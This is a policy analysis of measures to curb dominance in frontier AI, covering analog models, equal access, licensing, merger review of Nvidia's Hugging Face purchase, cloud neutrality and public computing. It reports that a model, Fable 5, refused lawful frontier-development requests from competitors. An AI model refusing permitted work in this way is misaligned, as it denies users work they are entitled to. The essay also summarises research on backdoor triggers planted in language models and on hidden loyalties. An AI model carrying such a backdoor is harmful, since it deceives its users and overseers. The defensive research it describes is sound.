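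The European Policy Centre complained in 2023 that talk of "frontier" risks gave the biggest companies a privileged place in government discussions of AI rules. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that large American developers are warning about risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales. This commercial interest is a good reason to check their warnings, but it doesn't make them false, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

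The new review process provides better evidence of unequal influence. Officials finished the framework on August 1 but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for its release. A start-up can't prepare for a review without knowing the rules, and the government could easily publish them.

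Large companies could capture a disclosure law as well. If every developer had to publish its methods, a start-up with a good idea and few chips would lose its only advantage, because the leading companies could run the same idea on a hundred times as many chips. A law meant to help newcomers should therefore apply only to developers above a high threshold for revenue or computing power. The leading companies might also lobby for security standards so expensive that only another large company could qualify to receive their technology. An independent body that includes start-ups and academics could set the standards instead, and public money could help small recipients meet them.

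Whoever vets the recipients also gains power. The Google order excludes any competitor that poses a risk to national security, and the Justice Department has a say in which competitors do. A few months after the judge wrote that condition, the Pentagon declared an American company a security risk during a contract dispute. A competitor that officials reject should be able to see the evidence and appeal to a judge.

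## Narrower duties to share and measures that need no disclosure

A government can try to limit a leading developer's dominance without making it hand over its weights or training recipe. It could instead require the developer to release a small model or sell rivals access on fair terms. It could also leave developers' secrets alone and deal with mergers, cloud computing and the difficulty of switching suppliers. Most of these measures would be cheaper than full publication and easier to defend in court, but each deals with only one or two sources of dominance.

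### Small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any developer releasing a frontier model should also release, within one to three months, an "analog" with between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many weights. The developer would train the analog on the same data, with a similar architecture, then distill the large model into it. Anyone could download the analog under a permissive licence, along with a general description of the data and enough documentation to repeat the process. Outside researchers could then look for ways to make the small model safer, and the developer could apply what they found to the large one.

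The range of sizes is wide so that rivals can't work out how big the large model is. An analog with 10 billion weights could belong to a model with 200 billion to 2 trillion.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget:

- $70,053 for 5,700 hours of chip time to train it
- $12,290 to distill the large model into it
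- $8,603 for safety training
- $1,813 to host the weights for three years.

This looks much too low if the developer really uses the same data. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of data, so an analog with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the weights would need about the same share of the computing. If the large model's training run cost $2 billion, the analog's would cost $10 million to $100 million. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the analog to reuse the large model's data and training systems, but this would save more staff time than chip time. Even so, a company that can spend $2 billion on one model could afford to spend $100 million on the analog.

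The proposal depends more on whether safety methods carry over from small models to large ones. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden flaw that made a model with half a billion weights misbehave in response to a trigger. They found a steering vector that almost eliminated the problem, and used a small neural network to translate it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The translated vectors cut the trigger's success rate in those models from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, within two percentage points of the rate with vectors made specially for each model. Another team moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors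 made for the larger model. The computing for the experiments cost less than $80.

These results are encouraging, but the larger model had at most eight times as many weights as the smaller one, while an analog would have to stand in for a model 20 to 200 times its size. Some of the most worrying abilities, such as carrying out a long cyberattack without help, might not appear in a small model. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that behaviour unique to the largest models could limit what researchers learn from analogs, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage.

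All four work for Martian, a company that sells software for choosing among AI models, and one of them led the first experiment. Such a company would probably find free small copies of every frontier model useful, though so would many academics.

They also point to Meta's Llama models, which more than 60 safety studies have used, apparently without hurting Meta's sales. But Llama was Meta's main family of models at the time, and Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so this is weak evidence about a company that depends on selling access to its best model.

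An analog would do very little to reduce dominance, because it would be too weak to compete with the large model. It would give outsiders something to inspect, but a developer that had trained a hidden loyalty into the large model could leave the loyalty out of the analog.

### Selling access on equal terms

An equal-access rule would make a leading developer offer rivals the same models, prices, speeds and usage limits as it gives its other customers and its own products. The rule is meant to stop a developer from using its model to take over the markets for products built on that model. Antitrust law currently gives rivals little help, but a legislature could create the duty in advance.

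Requiring a developer to charge everyone the same price isn't enough to protect competitors. Suppose a developer charges makers of coding tools $12 a month per user for its model, and sells its own coding tool for $15. A competitor that matches that price has $3 a month per user to cover everything else. The developer may charge its own tool $12 on paper too, but that money stays inside the company. If running the model costs $4 a user, the developer has $11. A regulator would have to compare the access price with the price of the finished product, and keep doing so as both changed.

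Equal-access rules also create a security problem, because some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected defenders, and a rule that forced it to sell to everyone would have defeated the purpose of that restriction. The rule could instead require developers to publish criteria for access that apply equally to competitors, with a right of appeal.

Equal access wouldn't help with models that developers keep for their own research. It might even encourage them to keep more models to themselves if selling one meant selling it to their closest competitors.

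### Clauses that forbid building competitors

Anthropic's terms of service ban customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A legislature could make such clauses unenforceable, much as California does with most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. This would matter most if one developer were far ahead.

The law would need to separate two uses of a model. A start-up might ask Claude to help write the code for its training system, which is help that any good engineer could give. Or it might collect millions of Claude's answers and train its own model on them, which copies part of what Anthropic sells. A legislature could protect the first use and let developers forbid the second. Some uses would still be hard to classify, such as when a start-up has Claude grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning.

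Removing the clause wouldn't remove technical restrictions. Fable 5 refused requests for help with frontier AI development whether or not Anthropic could have enforced a contract against the customer. To prevent this, the law would also have to stop developers from refusing lawful requests merely because they came from competitors. But Anthropic gave safety as its reason for the restriction, and a regulator would often struggle to tell a safety measure from a commercial one, especially when a restriction served both purposes.

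The main drawback is that followers would catch up faster, including foreign ones that the regulator can't inspect. Limiting the protection to companies that meet security standards would help, although someone would then have to decide which companies qualified.

### Compulsory licences and delayed release

A compulsory licence would require the developer to give rivals the weights or training recipe in return for payment. The regulator could choose who received the technology, so a licence would carry less risk of misuse than publication. But the recipients would still need chips and skilled engineers.

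The fee would be hard to set. In the earlier example of a $2 billion model, the leader lost $100 million for each month sooner that rivals matched it. A licence that saved rivals three months would therefore need to bring in $300 million to leave the leader no worse off. If the leader charged 1.5 per cent of revenue, the most that Xerox could charge under its settlement, licensees would need to sell $20 billion worth of services using the technology. A fee of $100 million from each of three rivals would raise the same amount, but no small company could pay it. Start-ups could more easily pay a percentage of sales, but the developer would be less certain of what it would earn.

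A duty to publish after a delay could insure against followers falling far behind. Suppose developers had to publish a model's weights 12 months after they first used it. While open-weight models are three to seven months behind, others would already have released something better by then, so the rule would have little effect on the leader or on what others could use. But if followers fell two years behind, the rule would give everyone a model that was only a year old.

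A year-old model could be much weaker than the newest one. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, the newest model could handle tasks about ten times as long. That might not matter to a hospital summarising patient records, but a company trying to compete at the frontier would be a long way behind. If AI took over AI research and progress sped up, a 12-month delay could be far too long.

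The waiting period has to start when the developer first uses the model internally, because otherwise the developer could avoid the duty by not selling the model. The regulator would also need the power to postpone dangerous releases. Under a 12-month rule, the weights of Mythos Preview would be due by April 2027, and many organisations might not have fixed the software flaws it can exploit by then. If the regulator postponed every strong model for this reason, the duty would provide very little insurance.

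### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger review doesn't require developers to share anything. In the United States, companies must notify the government of most large acquisitions and wait before completing them, and the government can ask a court to block any that may substantially lessen competition. This lets officials act before a company becomes dominant, which is rare in other antitrust cases.

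The biggest current test in AI is Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models and data. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to pay about $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, which hosts over 3 million models. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, with up to $1 billion set aside to keep employees from leaving.

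Nvidia and Hugging Face sell different things, so the purchase would hardly change the concentration index that regulators use for mergers between competitors. The worry is that Nvidia, which already dominates AI chips, could use Hugging Face to hold back other chipmakers. Euronews (2026) describes the site as largely neutral because developers can use it with any company's chips or cloud. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

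The price suggests that Nvidia wants more than Hugging Face's current earnings. Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies annual revenue of roughly $150 million. If owning the site brought Nvidia an extra $1 billion a year in chip sales and half of that was profit, the $500 million gain would be over three times Hugging Face's revenue. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to tighten Nvidia's grip on the software that AI developers use. Fortune (2026) says it would help protect Nvidia's position in chips.

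Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support every model builder and competing chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Nvidia could keep this promise and still favour itself, for example by making sure new models work on its chips first, or by making those chips the default when someone clicks a button to run a model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that Nvidia's purchase of the company would spread power. He says in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* that much of the power in AI now lies with proprietary APIs, and that Nvidia's backing would give them healthy competition. He hopes to reach 100 million users. His argument is plausible because Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and it already contributes more open models and data to the site than anyone else. If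 Nvidia treated developers badly, they could also move open models to another site, since the models are just files. But his argument is about competition with closed models, and the Justice Department is also asking whether Nvidia could use the site against its own rivals. The purchase could reduce competition among chipmakers even if it increases competition among models.

The government could sue to block the purchase or allow it on conditions. A court order that repeated Nvidia's promises would be much stronger than a blog post, because a judge could punish the company for breaking it. To enforce the order, officials would have to check technical decisions, such as which chips a popular program supported first. Blocking the deal would be easier to enforce, but it would not reduce Nvidia's share of the chip market.

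It isn't clear how hard the government will push. Stan reports that the Justice Department declined to comment on the deal but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. EconoTimes reported on December 4 that the companies still hoped to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

### Deals that avoid merger review

A company can get most of what it wants from a competitor without acquiring it. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and to hire its top executives. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which senators said Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". Other companies can still license the technology, but the senators thought the licence would be worth less because the people most likely to improve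 the technology had left.

The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* says that officials opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and have sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Congress could close the gap by making companies report any deal that combines a large licence with the hiring of a competitor's key staff. The rule would need a high threshold, since engineers often change jobs and most licences are harmless.

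Blocking acquisitions under merger law also does nothing to limit a company that grows on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, reached the frontier mainly by building better models.

A break-up would go further. The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the possibility on December 3, saying "maybe the right answer here is we get more competition". Separating Nvidia's chip business from its software and its stakes in AI companies would remove much of its motive to favour its own products. But the separate chip business would still sell most of the world's AI chips, and customers would have no more suppliers to choose from.

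### Separating or regulating cloud providers

Cloud companies can favour their own AI models because their competitors rent computing power from them. A neutrality rule would make a cloud company treat outside developers as well as it treats its own. Structural separation would bar it from owning a developer, much as Congress barred railways in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

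Neutrality is hard to define when there aren't enough chips. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Its own laboratory wants 600 megawatts and two outside developers want 500 each. If the capacity goes to the highest bidder, the laboratory can outbid the others because its payment goes back to the company that owns it. If the company cuts every request by the same proportion, the laboratory gets 375 megawatts and the others get about 312 each, but next time all three will ask for more than they need.

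Separation avoids this, because an independent cloud company has no laboratory to favour. But it would split Google's chip designers from the people who build Gemini, and some of the savings from designing chips and models together could disappear. If Gemini's developer then couldn't raise enough money by itself, one of the three strongest frontier competitors would weaken.

A neutrality rule could also reduce the supply of chips for rent. If leasing chips to one rival meant that SpaceX and Meta had to lease to every rival, they might keep all their chips for themselves. Applying the rule only to companies whose main cloud business already serves the public would reduce this risk.

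Neither measure adds chips or suppliers. They also don't limit large customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could still outbid other developers for most of the capacity at a perfectly neutral cloud company.

### Making it easier to switch

Data portability lets customers take their records to another supplier. For a chatbot, these might include past conversations, saved preferences and the examples a company used to customise its model. Interoperability lets products from different suppliers work together, for instance by accepting requests in the same format. Both make it easier to switch suppliers without requiring a developer to reveal how it trains its models.

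Suppose a company would save $50,000 a month by moving to a cheaper model, but the move would cost $600,000. The company would need a year to recover that cost, and by then both models would be out of date. If portability and common formats cut the cost to $100,000, it would need only two months.

Konwinski uses the early internet as an example of what common standards can do. Telephone and computer companies had good reasons to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that connected different networks, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. New companies could then start without asking anyone's permission. The example is a good argument for open interfaces. It applies less well to frontier models, because a person with a cheap computer could build a website in 1995, whereas a new frontier model costs billions however open the standards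 are.

The EU has applied this idea to cloud computing. Its Data Act, adopted in 2023, bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch, starting in January 2027. In AI, many developers already accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so a legal standard might add little for simple uses. It could help more with agents, which build up long records of how a company works and connect to many of its systems.

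Portability creates a privacy risk, because someone's saved conversations often contain other people's secrets. Setting a standard too early could also make it harder to introduce better designs. A company that switches from a closed model can take the examples it used to customise it, but not the customised weights, and its staff will still have to learn what the new model does badly.

### Public computing and a research commons

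A government could also pay for computing power and let universities, charities and start-ups use it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The cost of public computing power depends on what it is for. A 150-megawatt cluster would cost about $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion a year at the usual annual rent of $10 million to $15 million a megawatt. It would have only 3 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic expects to have by the end of 2026, but most leading Chinese developers have between 100 and 200 megawatts each, and their models are only months behind the frontier. One well-run public project could therefore probably build a strong model with such a cluster, although the Chinese developers have also had some help from distillation. If a thousand research teams shared the cluster equally, each would have 0.15 megawatts,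 which is enough for useful experiments but not for training anything close to a frontier model.

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would bring together leading scientists from many institutions and give them the resources for frontier research. It would need frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, operational staff, and money from governments and donors. He argues that researchers shouldn't have to join a secretive company to work at the frontier, and that safety improves when many people can find and correct mistakes. Researchers at the Open Frontier meeting in June 2026 resolved to build such a commons.

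He doesn't expect the commons to match the budgets of the biggest developers. He thinks scarcity could push researchers towards new architectures and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook, and DeepSeek's techniques for saving computing power are some evidence for this. But the leading developers could also use anything the commons published, so it is more likely to increase the number of people who understand frontier AI than to reduce the leaders' advantage.

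Someone would also have to decide which projects got the chips. If the government paid, an official could favour politically convenient research or threaten to withdraw access. Long grants and an independent committee would reduce that risk. The chips would probably come from Nvidia, so some of the public money would strengthen a company whose dominance other measures are meant to limit.

### Protecting open-weight releases

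Developers who release weights worry that victims of a crime might sue them because the criminal used their model, and that a future government might restrict open models altogether, as the US government considered doing in the summer of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote an open letter defending open weights, which he said help spread leadership in AI across companies and institutions.

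A legal safe harbour would protect developers from liability for what others later did with a model, provided the developers had honestly met certain conditions. A developer might have to test whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, let an outside body check the results, and publish its reasons for releasing the weights. The law could also require the government to show evidence of serious danger before banning downloads of a model.

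This would help customers who don't want to depend on a closed developer or on the government that regulates it. But protection from lawsuits gives developers less reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss. If the tests were poor, victims could be left without compensation or a way to get the weights withdrawn. Protection should therefore end if a developer hides a known danger, and the tests should change as models improve.

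A safe harbour doesn't require anyone to release a model. Meta had commercial reasons to keep Muse Spark closed, and better legal protection might not have changed that decision.

Many people would get little use from open weights or public computing without the other. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold one copy. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, running them all year costs about $385,000. A bank could easily afford that, but a small charity or a university department might be unable to run the model even if it were free. If researchers had public computing but no open weights, they would have to use most of their computing allowance to train a strong model from scratch, or pay for a closed model that they couldn't inspect.

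The argument is weaker for businesses, because many cloud companies compete to run open models and charge customers only for what they use. It is much stronger for research that involves changing a model or studying its internal workings, because this work usually requires both the weights and a lot of dedicated chips.

### The case for waiting

Some scholars would not adopt any of these measures yet. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, opposes antitrust intervention in generative AI before there is evidence of harm. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, has also favoured relying on existing law. Authorities can already challenge mergers, exclusive contracts and attempts to make customers buy one product to get another.

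Predictions about the AI market have often been wrong. In 2022 it was reasonable to think that user data would entrench the first successful company. In 2023 Meta looked like a dependable source of open models. A law based on either belief would now need rewriting. An early ban on investments by large technology companies might also have left Google with far less competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic needed money and computing power from such companies to reach the frontier.

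The reply is that ordinary antitrust law may take effect only after a developer has become dominant. The Google search case, which began in 2020, was still before the appeals court in December 2026. An AI developer could build a commanding lead, sign up the best chip suppliers and spend its profits on lobbying in much less than six years. If AI took over AI research, the lead might grow within months.

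Suppose early rules cost $2 billion a year in lost efficiency, lasting dominance would cost $100 billion, and the rules would prevent it half the time. The rules would be worth having if the chance of dominance was above 4 per cent a year. But if a later lawsuit could undo 80 per cent of the harm, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. Someone who trusts courts to repair the damage can therefore reasonably accept a higher risk of dominance before supporting early rules than someone who doesn't.

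The case for waiting is also stronger for access rules than for merger review or public computing. A regulator could impose equal access within months if a developer pulled ahead. Separating two companies that have merged is much harder, and a new public data centre might wait years for a grid connection.

A legislature could pass an access rule now but have it take effect only if every rival fell more than, say, 12 months behind the leading developer. This would avoid burdening a competitive market, and developers would know in advance what to expect. Officials would need to compare unreleased models as well as those on sale, or the rule might take effect too late.

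### What each measure could do

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would reduce five sources of dominance.

| Measure | Secret methods | Scarce computing power | Favouring one's own products | Switching costs | Models kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog models | A little | No | No | No | No |
| Equal access | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on clauses against building competitors | A little | No | Partly | No | No |
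| Compulsory licence | Yes | No | Partly | No | Only if it covers them |
| Delayed release of weights | A little | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the clock starts at first use |
| Merger review | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Cloud neutrality or separation | No | Partly | Yes | A little | No |
| Portability and interoperability | No | No | A little | Yes | No |
| Public computing and research commons | A little | Partly | No | No | No |
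| Safe harbour for open weights | A little | No | A little | Partly | No |
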